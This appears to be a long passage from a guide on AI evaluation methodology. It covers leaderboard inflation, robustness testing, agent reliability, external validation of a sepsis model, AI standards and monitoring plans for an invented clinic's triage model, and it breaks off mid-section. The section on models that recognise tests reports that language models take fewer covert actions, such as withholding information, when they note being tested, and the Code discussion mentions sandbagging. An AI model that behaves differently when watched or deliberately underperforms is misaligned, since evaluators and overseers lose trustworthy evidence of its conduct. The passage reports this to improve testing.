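The same selection inflates the top score on a leaderboard, even if every entry is honest. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate this inflation in *SOTA or Luck?*. They repeatedly draw a random subset of the tasks, rank the entries on it, and compare the winner's score on the subset with its score on all the tasks. They then scale the difference to the size of the full benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, with 173 entries, they estimate that the two leaders' score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues tested the correction on 14 benchmarks by choosing winners on half the tasks and scoring them again on the other half. It reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

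Developers can also test variants privately and choose which scores to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that before Meta released Llama 4, it had tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers. The site let some developers withhold scores they did not want to publish. The researchers recommend publishing every submitted result. Several of them worked for Cohere, which competes on the same site.

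Outsiders rarely know how many variants a developer tried, so in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate how many hidden attempts a published lead could withstand before it stopped being significant. The answer depends on how similar the variants are. In their scenarios, 27 related variants raise the threshold for significance as much as 5 to 19 independent ones would. But of the 394 pairs of neighbouring models they examined on the Open LLM Leaderboard, 391 had leads too small to be significant even without any hidden attempts, so the more basic problem for most neighbours on that board is the lack of evidence for any real difference.

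### What the error bars leave out

The clinic's interval accounts for random variation in the choice of messages and in the model's answers. Collecting more messages would narrow the interval but wouldn't correct any fault in the test.

The ordinary standard error omits, among other things, the variation caused by the choice of prompt. When Su and colleagues varied the single character separating the worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o's MMLU score had a standard deviation of 8.8 points across 30 characters. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the ordinary standard error would be only 0.4 points. Evaluators can show some of this variation by testing several reasonable prompts and reporting all the scores.

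The interval also does not account for errors in the grader's verdicts, and Vaghasiya and colleagues found many. More runs can average out random variation, such as LiveMCPBench's spread of almost 19 points, but not a consistent bias in the grader.

Contamination can leave the true value outside the interval. If 200 of the clinic's test messages were near-copies, the true value would be 86.5%, below the interval's lower end of 87.1%.

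The interval also doesn't account for changes after release. If the share of urgent messages doubled, the model would miss about 400 a week, far more than the upper limit of 290 that the staff calculated from the test.

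## Test the system under changed conditions before release

The clinic's error bars apply only to messages like the 1,000 in the test. A robustness test measures how well the system performs under the changes in conditions that staff expect in use.

### Start from a list of expected changes

The list for the invented clinic might include patients from another town, later dates, hurried wording, a new date format in the patient records, and a record lookup that fails. For each change, the staff must decide whether the right answer stays the same. A patient who types "chest tight since this am, come in??" needs the same care as one who writes full sentences, so the nurse's label still applies. If a new guideline came out, a nurse would have to relabel the old messages. The staff need no new data for a rise in the share of urgent messages, because they have already calculated its effect.

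The staff then make or collect messages for each change and keep every other recorded setting fixed. Suppose each of these invented tests has 1,000 messages, 100 of them urgent:

| Condition | Source of the messages | Accuracy | Urgent messages caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | Past messages | 89.0% | 80 of 100 |
| Hurried wording | The same messages, rewritten | 87.5% | 74 of 100 |
| Record lookup fails | The same messages | 88.0% | 77 of 100 |
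| New date format in records | The same messages | 89.0% | 80 of 100 |
| Later date | The next two months | 88.4% | 78 of 100 |
| Another town | A second clinic | 88.0% | 65 of 100 |

Accuracy barely changes. It is the same in the other town as when the lookup fails, but the model misses 35 urgent messages in the other town and 23 when the lookup fails. The average across the five changed conditions also hides this difference, since it shows the model catching about 75 of 100 urgent messages. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) recommends reporting worst-case outcomes as well as averages. The second clinic would certainly want to see its own row.

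The worst result needs an error bar as well. The Wilson interval for 65 out of 100 is 55% to 74%. The lowest of several scores is also too low on average, for the same reason that the highest is too high. The staff should test the model on additional urgent messages from the other town before deciding that it is unfit for use there.

### Artificial changes and real ones

The hurried wording, failed lookup and new date format are artificial changes that are easy to make. Because the messages are otherwise the same, the staff can compare the verdicts message by message and attribute a clear drop to the one thing they changed.

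Artificial changes are limited to those someone can imagine. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite test questions the way people type in a hurry, with typos, fragments and "pls". They also changed the format of the data that tools return, for example from "14:00:00" to "2:00 PM". Their filter removed very short rewrites, but it could miss a longer one that had lost a detail, and a model that failed because of the missing detail would look less robust than it is. At the clinic, a nurse should read a sample of the rewrites to check that urgent questions still sound urgent.

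Messages from a later date or another town are closer to real use than artificially changed ones, but they take more work to obtain, because a nurse has to label them and the second clinic has to agree to share them. Several things also differ at once. The patients in the other town may be older, they may use other words for the same pain, and the nurse there may have a stricter idea of "urgent". The staff can't tell from the figure of 65 which of these differences matters, though they could test the last one by having their own nurse relabel the second clinic's messages. However, real data includes differences that nobody thought to list. It seems sensible to use artificial changes while developing the system and to test it on data from at least one other place or time before release.

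### Failing the same tasks or different ones

Simply repeating a test can also reveal a weakness that the average score hides. Suppose two agents each succeed in 70% of their attempts. One always fails the same tasks, while for the other every attempt at every task is an independent draw with a 70% chance of success. After five runs, their results look like this:

| | Always fails the same tasks | Every run is an independent draw |
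|---|---|---|
| Average success | 70% | 70% |
| Tasks solved at least once in five runs (pass@5) | 70% | 1 − 0.3⁵ = 99.8% |
| Tasks solved in all five runs (pass^5) | 70% | 0.7⁵ = 16.8% |

The first agent is easier to use safely because its owners can find the tasks it fails and give them to a person, whereas the second may fail any task on any day. Real agents fall somewhere between the two.

Rabanser and colleagues measure this property as outcome consistency. If p is the share of runs in which an agent solves a task, its outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks. This is 1 if the result of each task is the same in every run, and 0 if the agent solves every task half the time. The second agent's true value is 0.16, but if p were estimated from only five runs per task, the formula would give about 0.33 on average, because a few runs often agree by chance. An agent that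 fails every task also scores 1, so outcome consistency is hard to interpret without the agent's accuracy.

For the invented clinic, the two earlier runs imply a consistency of about 0.98. The 20 urgent messages the model missed are therefore mostly the same ones each time, so the staff can read them to look for a pattern. But a patient who resends one of them will probably get the same wrong verdict.

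### Reliability has risen more slowly than accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues tested agents built on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Their preprint covered 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, and the later conference version covers 15 models, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. The tasks came from two benchmarks:

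- GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding a fact online or reading a spreadsheet.
- τ-bench simulates customer service. The researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24.

They used twelve measures, which they group under four headings:

| Heading | What the measures compare | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcomes, types of action, order of actions, and costs across repeated runs | Outcomes varied for all models; agents chose similar actions but in a different order |
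| Robustness | Accuracy with failing tools, changed data formats or rephrased requests, divided by normal accuracy | Most models coped with failing tools and new formats; rephrasing hurt some models much more than others |
| Predictability | The agent's stated confidence with its actual success (calibration, discrimination and the Brier score) | Calibration improved; discrimination did not improve on GAIA |
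| Safety | How often an agent broke a rule, and how severe the violations were | Recent models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it states 80% confidence. Discrimination is the chance that it states more confidence on a task it solved than on one it failed. The Brier score combines the two by taking the squared gap between confidence and outcome. An agent that solves 70% of its tasks and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in choosing which answers to check. On τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance at separating solved tasks from failed ones, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. An organisation therefore can't assume an agent will ask for help when it needs it.

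Rephrasing the instructions hurt performance more on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline agent in τ-bench has only a few valid actions to choose from, which limits the harm from a misreading, while a GAIA agent searching the web may start in the wrong direction and never recover.

Over the 24 months, accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA. Overall reliability, the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. *What makes AI Agents Reliable?*, a summary of the preprint by the software company causaLens, puts the yearly gain on GAIA at about 0.21 for accuracy and 0.03 for reliability, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers leave safety out of the average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% would still score high.

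Part of the gap between accuracy and reliability may come from how the researchers built the score. Most models already scored close to the maximum on handling failing tools and changed formats, so those two measures had little room to rise. But they make up only two ninths of the overall score, so they can't explain the whole gap.

The test with failing tools also looks mild. The software made 20% of tool calls fail, but according to the published pseudocode it retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30% chance of recovery on the first retry, 50% on the second and 70% on the third. Only 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1% of calls would then end in an error that the agent had to handle. A high score on this test is therefore weak evidence that an agent can cope with a tool that is down all morning. The clinic's own test, in which every lookup fails, is harsher and probably more useful.

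Rabanser and colleagues defend measuring reliability separately against the objection that a good enough model will be reliable anyway. An agent that solved every task would be consistent, but they reply that current agents are far from that point and that two agents with the same accuracy can still fail in very different ways. Their data support this for the models they tested, though they used one scaffold per benchmark and a single τ-bench task is worth almost 4 points. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which also suggests that consistency does not come automatically with ability.

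### A sepsis model at other hospitals

In medicine, testing a model on data from another place is called external validation. A well-known case involves a model released in 2018 by Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records. The model estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic developed and validated the model with data from 405,000 patient encounters. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

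Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its documents, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Patient Safety Solutions gives the sensitivity as 33% and the specificity as 83%. At those rates, the model caught about 840 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis, missed about 1,710 and raised a false alarm for about 6,100 other stays.

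Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. Some of the gap between their results may therefore come from the labels rather than the patients. Scoring the same Michigan patients by both definitions would show how much.

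Another likely reason is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so this input partly stands in for the answer, like the blood-pressure drugs in the earlier example of leakage. A model can get a good score this way without warning doctors of anything they don't know.

In 2022, Epic released a second version that addressed these criticisms of its method and that hospitals can tune on their own past data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it. The second version did better than the first at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first. Epic's own tests of the second version gave AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86.

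| Health system | AUC | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | Alert threshold that catches 60% of cases | Flagged encounters with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 39% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 44% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 72% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 60% | 35 | 20% |

The model did better where more sepsis cases began in the emergency department, probably because sepsis that develops during a long stay is harder to predict. The alert threshold does not carry over from one hospital to another. At Emory's threshold of 37, the model would catch fewer than 60% of Michigan's cases. The study covers a huge number of encounters but only four health systems, so it gives a fifth only a rough idea of what to expect.

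Doctors at these sites could see the new model's alerts, which may have prompted some of the antibiotic and culture orders that the study used to define sepsis. That would make the model look better than it is. The sepsis rate did not change noticeably after the switch, which suggests that any such effect was small.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, avoided this problem by testing the second version while doctors could not see its scores. They ran the untuned model on 31,951 stays at three hospitals in the Boston area. When they counted each stay once, by its highest relevant score, the AUC was 0.86, with about 6 false alerts for every true one. But the model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and doctors have to judge each alert as it appears. When they checked at each hour whether sepsis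 followed within the next eight hours, the average AUC was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one.

Changing what was counted lowered the AUC by 0.24 on the same patients, while the AUC varied by only 0.10 across the four health systems in the other study. That study also scored individual predictions and got AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours, but its models were tuned and its method differed, so the results aren't directly comparable. Both studies suggest that a hospital should test the model on its own patients and count alerts the way its doctors will receive them.

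Epic reported that 95 health care organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the second version as of August 2025. More than 100 organisations still used the first.

### Changes that nobody listed

The second version gives unreliable scores in the first hour of a patient's visit if there is no blood count yet, so Epic recommends ignoring them. This left 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan without a usable score before sepsis began. The study excluded these patients, so its AUCs don't reflect them. Few developers would have thought to test the effect of a slower hospital laboratory, and it took data from real hospitals to show how much it matters.

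Data from other hospitals can show only differences that already exist, so it can't show how the model would handle a new disease or a form redesigned next year. Rabanser and colleagues also note that their tests leave out deliberate attacks, new versions of the tools an agent uses and changes in document layout. If the clinic's model passes all five tests, the staff know how it handles those five changes, but any promise about other changes depends on an assumption about how different the messages can become. When something unexpected happens in use, they can add it to the tests for the next version.

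## Judge what a standard test can guarantee

Any promise about messages unlike those in the test depends on how different they can become. The total variation distance puts a number on this. For the test distribution P and the distribution in use Q, the distance d is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one set of cases. If the loss for each case lies between 0 and 1, then

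|risk on Q − risk on P| ≤ d

The reason is that we can turn P into Q by replacing a share d of the cases. This raises the risk by at most d, and by the full d only if the model was right on every case removed and is wrong on every case added.

Suppose a new kind of message, such as one that an app has translated from another language, replaces 5% of the invented clinic's messages. The model still gets 11% of the other 95% wrong, which contributes 0.95 × 11% = 10.45% to the error rate. The new messages add nothing if the model gets them all right and 5 points if it gets them all wrong, so the error rate can be anything from about 10.5% to 15.5%. The general bound, with d = 5 points, allows a wider range of 6% to 16% because it also covers the case where the new messages replace only ones that the model used to get right, or only ones it used to get wrong.

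This calculation treats the 11% as exact. With the 95% interval from the test, 9.2% to 13.1%, the range becomes 8.7% to 17.4%. Even if the error rate stays within this range, the number of missed urgent messages can more than triple. If all 500 new messages a week are urgent and the model misses every one, the clinic misses 690 urgent messages a week instead of 200.

The real effect is often much smaller than the bound. When the share of urgent messages rises from 10% to 20%, d is 10 points, but the clinic's accuracy falls by only 1 point.

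Nobody knows d before release. It is also hard to estimate afterwards, because almost every message is unique, so two samples can have no message in common even if nothing has changed. The distance covers the right answers as well as the messages. If a new guideline changes the right answer for 5% of messages, d is 5 points, even if the messages themselves stay the same.

The staff can still use the bound to work out how large a d they can tolerate. If they can accept an error rate of 15%, an error rate of 11% on P is good enough as long as d is no more than 4 points. Whether d will stay within that limit is a judgement about patients, apps and guidelines, which more testing on old messages cannot settle.

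### Models that recognise a test

The bound assumes that the model treats a case the same way in a test as in real use, but some language models can tell the two apart. Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that newer ones have overtaken, distinguished test samples from real ones with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

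A model that recognises a test makes the result less reliable only if it then behaves differently. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues found causal evidence that models take fewer covert actions, such as withholding information from the user, when their written reasoning mentions being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is increasingly common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and warns that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

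A test can itself be a changed condition. If every test prompt contains a mark that real prompts lack, such as a made-up patient name, the two sets of prompts do not overlap. The total variation distance between them is then 1, and the bound allows any error rate from 0 to 100%. Testers normally ignore this because they assume the mark does not affect the answers. If the model recognises tests, they need evidence for that assumption.

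Most of this evidence comes from safety tests, so the concern seems smaller for a model that only sorts messages. The clinic can easily reduce it by sending test messages through the live system in the same format as real ones.

### Procedure, score and management

People often call a system "certified" without saying what the certificate covers. A standard can specify how to test, what score to reach, or how an organisation manages its testing.

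A supplier that follows a procedure standard has shown that its 89% came from a known method, but 89% may still be too low. A score standard sets a minimum, which is hard to choose well. A 90% accuracy minimum would reject the clinic's model and accept the program that marks every message as routine. A management standard covers matters such as who approves a release and how staff record and correct faults, so a well-run company could meet it and still sell a poor model.

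The table shows where some of the main documents stood in late 2026.

| Document | Subject | What following it shows | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, Appendix 3 | Procedure | The developer evaluated a powerful general-purpose model rigorously | Voluntary way to comply with the AI Act |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Score, without a number | A high-risk system is accurate and robust enough for its purpose | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
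| prEN 18229-4 and 18229-5 | Accuracy and robustness | Nothing yet | None; still in development |
| EN 18286 | Management | The provider has a quality management system | Voluntary; supports a presumption of conformity with Article 17 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 and 24029-3 | Procedure | The tester assessed a neural network's robustness by formal or statistical methods | Voluntary; part 3 was a draft in December 2025 |
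| NIST TEVV-Athlon | Procedure for designing tests | The tests follow from the organisation's own goals | None; a draft for voluntary use |

### The Code of Practice

When Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) examined evaluations of general-purpose AI, the EU was the only jurisdiction that required them, and no standards existed for their quality. They proposed four criteria, including internal validity (the result is sound for the conditions tested), external validity (the result carries over to other conditions) and reproducibility. The Code of Practice of July 2025 requires developers who sign it to meet these three.

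Appendix 3 of the Code, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, also requires signatories to test a model with tools and scaffolds equivalent to those it will have in use. They must minimise the risk of sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse in a test. Evaluation teams need enough time, and the Code gives at least 20 business days as suitable for most risks. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless the developer has searched properly and found nobody qualified, or the model counts as no more dangerous than one already considered safe.

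That last exemption depends partly on the new model scoring no higher than the older one on quick benchmarks. In a test for dangerous abilities, a low score favors the developer, so a faulty harness can make a model look safe. The token limit that made GPT-5.4 fail almost every question in SecEval would have had this effect. The Code reduces the risk by requiring a safety margin for measurement errors, and by ruling out the exemption if there are other reasons to think the new model is riskier.

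The Code applies to few companies. Its chairs assumed that 5 to 15 providers would fall under the rules for the most powerful models. Those providers may also show that they comply with the law by other means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules since August 2026. Only following harmonised standards, not the Code, brings a presumption of conformity. The Commission had not requested any such standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline.

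### Article 15 and the missing standards

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life. It sets no figure, but providers must state their system's accuracy in its instructions. Other articles cover monitoring after release. If the invented clinic were in the EU, its model might count as high-risk, either as an emergency triage system or a medical device. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the duties begin on 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's own list of uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

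Harmonised standards are supposed to turn such general requirements into something engineers can follow. The European Commission requests them from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. Its *General FAQ* explains that the Commission then checks whether a finished standard reflects the law and, if so, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a provider who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers, though they can rebut that presumption with evidence.

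EN 18286 is the first AI standard to get this far. It covers quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, according to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, dates the standard's adoption to 12 July 2026 and its legal effect to 14 October. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that the presumption extends to Article 17, on quality management. The presumption does not extend to Article 15, so in late 2026 a provider could gain a presumption that it manages quality properly, but not that its model is accurate enough.

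The standards on accuracy and robustness are much further behind. CEN and CENELEC first planned to cover both in Part 2 of a series on trustworthy AI. The German standards body DIN's project page, *AI trustworthiness framework*, shows that work on a separate accuracy standard began on 4 August 2026, and DIN gives the same date for robustness. The accuracy standard is not specific to any sector, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, so it seems unlikely to specify how many urgent messages a clinic's model may miss.

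### International standards and the American draft

ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, publish voluntary standards that become binding only if a law or contract requires them. Several describe ways of testing. Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2* describes one on formal methods for proving that a neural network is robust. Such a proof might show that changing each pixel's brightness by up to 1% never alters the network's classification of an X-ray. It covers every change within that limit, which no finite set of test images can do, but it does not cover images from a new type of scanner. A companion draft from ISO/IEC (2025) covers statistical methods. ISO/IEC 25059 instead provides common terms for the qualities of an AI system, which a provider can use to check whether its list of requirements is complete.

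In August 2026, the US standards institute NIST published a draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), that leaves the choice of tests to each organisation. (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation.) Its four-stage method for designing an assessment starts from the organisation's own objectives and ends with a set of "events" and "tools" that produce data on whatever the organisation wants to measure. The clinic might decide that missed emergencies matter most and design its events around those. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) contrasts this approach with one-size-fits-all tests. The comment period closed on 6 October 2026. NIST's AI 800-2 draft and the international network's guidance, which are also voluntary, are closer to ordinary procedure standards because they describe how to run a benchmark.

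### Arguments about standardisation

Scores are easier to compare if everyone uses the same procedure. If developers report results from different scaffolds, as in the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Medium, the weaker model can look better. But any fixed set-up may suit some models better than others, so a common test can be unfair even if it is precise.

A shared test also gives outsiders a chance to find its errors. A company's private test might contain as many faulty tasks as SWE-bench Verified without anyone noticing. But outside checking can be slow. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified passed an expert review in 2024, and OpenAI did not publish its audit until 2026.

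Fixed rules leave developers less room to choose settings that favor their models. Su and colleagues could put any model in first place by changing the character that separates the worked examples, and a standard could specify that character in advance. But developers could still choose which results to publish, as Meta could after testing 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, so a standard would also have to require them to report every attempt.

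The most familiar objection is that developers will optimise for the test. If permission to sell a product depends on a score, developers have a strong reason to train for it, and the score can rise without any benefit to users. Keeping the test data secret, as in NIST's AITE programme, makes this harder, but developers can still learn what kinds of question to expect.

Another objection is that a single procedure suits few uses. A test for sorting patients' messages is of little help to a bank. TEVV-Athlon answers this by standardising how organisations design their tests, but then scores from different organisations are no longer comparable. The clinic could reasonably use a common test to shortlist models and its own test to decide whether any of them is good enough.

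An error in a shared test also affects everyone who uses it. When Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, it cast doubt on every score from the old version. Errors in separate private tests would at least differ from one another. But a single correction can fix a shared test for everyone, if scores carry a version number and someone has kept the answers. It seems wise not to rely on only one test, however good its reputation.

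Standards also go out of date, and some in the EU may do so before they are finished. The Commission asked for standards in May 2023, and CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Meanwhile, the Spanish AI agency AESIA published a non-binding guide to robustness that refers readers to the draft of Part 2, then called "Accuracy and Robustness". StandICT.eu now lists Part 2 as a standard on transparency.

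To develop standards faster, CEN and CENELEC can skip the formal vote on a draft if the public consultation goes well, and leave the comments for the next version, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Critics think this weakens the principle of consensus, according to the law firm CMS. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman called for more openness in the process in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

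A better way to keep a test standard up to date may be to put the parts that change slowly and the parts that change quickly in separate documents. The rules for recording settings, stating uncertainty and reporting failed attempts need not change with every new model. Test items and scaffolds do need to change, and they could have version numbers and regular reviews. The chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter suggested reviewing it on a regular schedule, for example every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases. There seems to be a strong case for standardising the recording and reporting rules. A single pass mark has little to support it, because the right mark depends on how much harm a mistake would do in each use.

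### What a certificate should state

A certificate should let readers tell whether their system is the one that was tested and whether their conditions resemble those of the test. The European Defence Agency suggests a useful way to divide the results, with separate evidence on data similar to the training data, on data with some variation, and on whether the system can identify data that is significantly different. The clinic has no evidence of the last kind, and its certificate should state this.

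| Item | Entry in the invented clinic's certificate |
|---|---|
| System | Model A, version 2.1, with prompt 1.0 and the lookup of patient records |
| Test date | 3 March; the certificate lasts one year at most |
| Procedure | The clinic's written record, which anyone checking the certificate may read |
| Conditions | 1,000 past messages from this clinic, 100 of them urgent |
| Result | 89% right (95% interval 86.9% to 90.8%); 80 of 100 urgent messages caught (71% to 87%) |
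| Worst changed condition | Another town: 65 of 100 urgent messages caught (55% to 74%) |
| Not tested | Deliberate attacks; recognising messages of an unfamiliar kind |
| Changes to the system that end validity | A new model version; any edit to the prompt or the lookup |
| Changes in use that end validity | A new guideline on what is urgent; a new source of messages, such as an app; use at another clinic |
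| Discoveries that end validity | Leaked test messages, or wrong labels that alter the result |

The one-year limit is arbitrary, but without a limit the certificate would remain valid through any change that nobody noticed. Changes in use are easy to leave out because they do not involve the supplier. The AI Act's transitional rule has a similar gap, because a high-risk system already on the market when the new duties begin generally comes under them only if its design later changes significantly. A new guideline can immediately make the clinic's 89% wrong without any change to the system's design.

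## Plan the monitoring before release

A certificate that lapses when a guideline changes helps only if somebody notices the change and has the authority to act. So before release, the clinic's staff need to decide what to log, which baseline to keep, which measures to follow, how large a fall in those measures matters, how often to check them and who must act. If they wait until the results look bad, they will be tempted to set a limit that the results have not quite crossed.

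Practitioners have trouble with all of these decisions. For the US standards institute's report NIST AI 800-4, published in March 2026, Rao and colleagues held three workshops in the spring of 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. (The report gives the total attendance as over 250, but its figures for the three workshops, 33, 26 and 157, add up to 216.) Attendees asked whether anyone had established baselines, and wanted thresholds that would trigger a review. They lacked good labelled data to check answers against, their logs were scattered over several systems, and they worried that monitoring would invade users' privacy. These findings show what people in the field find hard, but not how common each problem is. The report focuses on generative AI and mostly lists problems, so the clinic can take questions from it but will have to find most of the answers itself.

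### What to log

For each message, the hypothetical clinic should store the prompt, the answer, the result of the record lookup, the model version and the verdict. It should also store what the staff did next and when, because a later outcome is hard to interpret without knowing whether a nurse had already called the patient.

The message is in the mail system, the answer comes from the provider's server, and the nurse's call is in the patient record. The simplest way to link these records is to give every message one identifying number and use it in all three systems. Doing this before release is much easier than matching records by time of day afterwards.

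Removing names does not make such a log anonymous. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of activity can identify a user even if the identifier reveals nothing. Recording less detail protects patients better but gives staff less information. The clinic has to keep the full text because a patient may ask about a decision, but the people who watch the weekly figures don't need to see it. They can work from a second table with only the number, the week, the verdict, the label and a few broad facts such as age group.

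### Which baseline to keep

The clinic can use the 1,000 test messages and their results as a baseline, but those messages are from the past. It can add a silent run, in which the model sorts live messages for a few weeks while nobody sees its output and nurses work as before. This shows how the model performs on current messages before it can affect patients.

The silent run also shows how much the figures vary in ordinary weeks. With 10,000 messages a week, if only chance caused the variation, the share of flagged messages would stay within about 0.7 points of 17% in most weeks. Holidays and colds will probably move it more than that, so a limit based on chance alone would be crossed constantly.

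Using only the first months after release as the baseline is risky. If the model already performed worse on the first day than it did in testing, later comparisons would show steady performance and hide the gap.

### Which measures to follow

Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories. The examples in the last column are for the invented clinic.

| Category | Question | What the clinic could measure |
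|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Accuracy; share of urgent messages caught |
| Operations | Is the service consistent? | Response time; failed lookups; unreadable answers |
| Human factors | Is the system clear and useful to people? | How often nurses overrule a flag; how long flagged messages wait |
| Security | Can people attack or misuse it? | Messages that contain instructions to the model |
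| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Who opened the full log; whether old entries were deleted on time |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people more widely? | Whether some groups of patients wait longer than others |

Workshop attendees mentioned the streetlight effect, which means searching where the data are easy to get. The clinic can count failed lookups and flags every day with almost no effort, but counting missed emergencies requires a nurse to read messages that the model labeled routine. A plan that includes only the easy measures would omit missed emergencies, which are the most important thing to track.

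### How large a fall matters

Dolin and colleagues argue that monitoring in digital health should consist of hypothesis tests stated in advance, with known rates of false alarms and missed changes. They describe current checks as manual, sporadic and often based on averages, so patients may come to harm before a clinician notices a decline in performance. Their procedure first tests whether the data have changed. If so, it tests whether performance has fallen, and then looks for the patients most affected.

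They propose two tests of the performance score. Let M₀ be performance before release and M₁ performance now. The first test starts from the assumption that any fall is tolerable, and raises an alarm if the evidence against this is strong enough:

H₀: M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ

H₁: M₀ − M₁ > τ

Here τ is the largest fall that the users will accept. The second test assumes that M₁ is at least some minimum level, and raises an alarm if it is clearly lower. The clinic needs both tests because the fixed minimum keeps small losses from adding up unnoticed. If the staff reset the baseline with every new model version and accept a fall of 2 points each time, performance could fall by 10 points over five versions without the first test raising an alarm.

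A further test checks which cases the model gets right. The average may stay at 89% even if the model improves on adults' messages and gets worse on those about infants.

The cost of these tests is in labels. Suppose accuracy falls from 89% to 84%, which means 500 more mistakes a week. For an 80% chance of noticing any fall, with a 2.5% rate of false alarms (half the usual 5%, because only a fall raises an alarm), the staff need

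n = (1.96 × √(0.89 × 0.11) + 0.84 × √(0.84 × 0.16))² / 0.05² ≈ 340

labelled messages. This treats the 89% as exact. It is itself an estimate from 1,000 messages, and allowing for that raises the number to about 560. Tolerating a fall of 2 points raises it too. The staff then have to show that 84% is below 87%, which takes about 1,040 labels even if the baseline is exact.

### Objections to monitoring by hypothesis test

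The main difficulty with this scheme is that the model counts as acceptable until the data show otherwise, so a clinic that collects few labels will rarely get an alarm. With 50 labelled messages, the test would miss a real fall to 84% about three times in four. Dolin and colleagues say their first test is useful for demonstrating sustained performance, but the absence of an alarm doesn't show that performance has been sustained.

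The clinic can reverse the hypotheses by assuming that accuracy has fallen to 84% or below and continuing to use the model only if the data rule this out. If accuracy is still 89%, about 385 labels give an 80% chance of ruling it out. That is only slightly more than 340, and having too few labels now makes the clinic more likely to stop using the model. This seems the better default for a system that sorts emergencies.

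Testing in two stages can also miss problems that a single test would catch. If the test for changed data and the test for lower performance each have an 80% chance of detecting a problem, the chance that both detect it may be as low as 60%. It seems wiser to check performance on a schedule, whether or not the data appear to have changed.

Dolin and colleagues compare their approach with three rivals:

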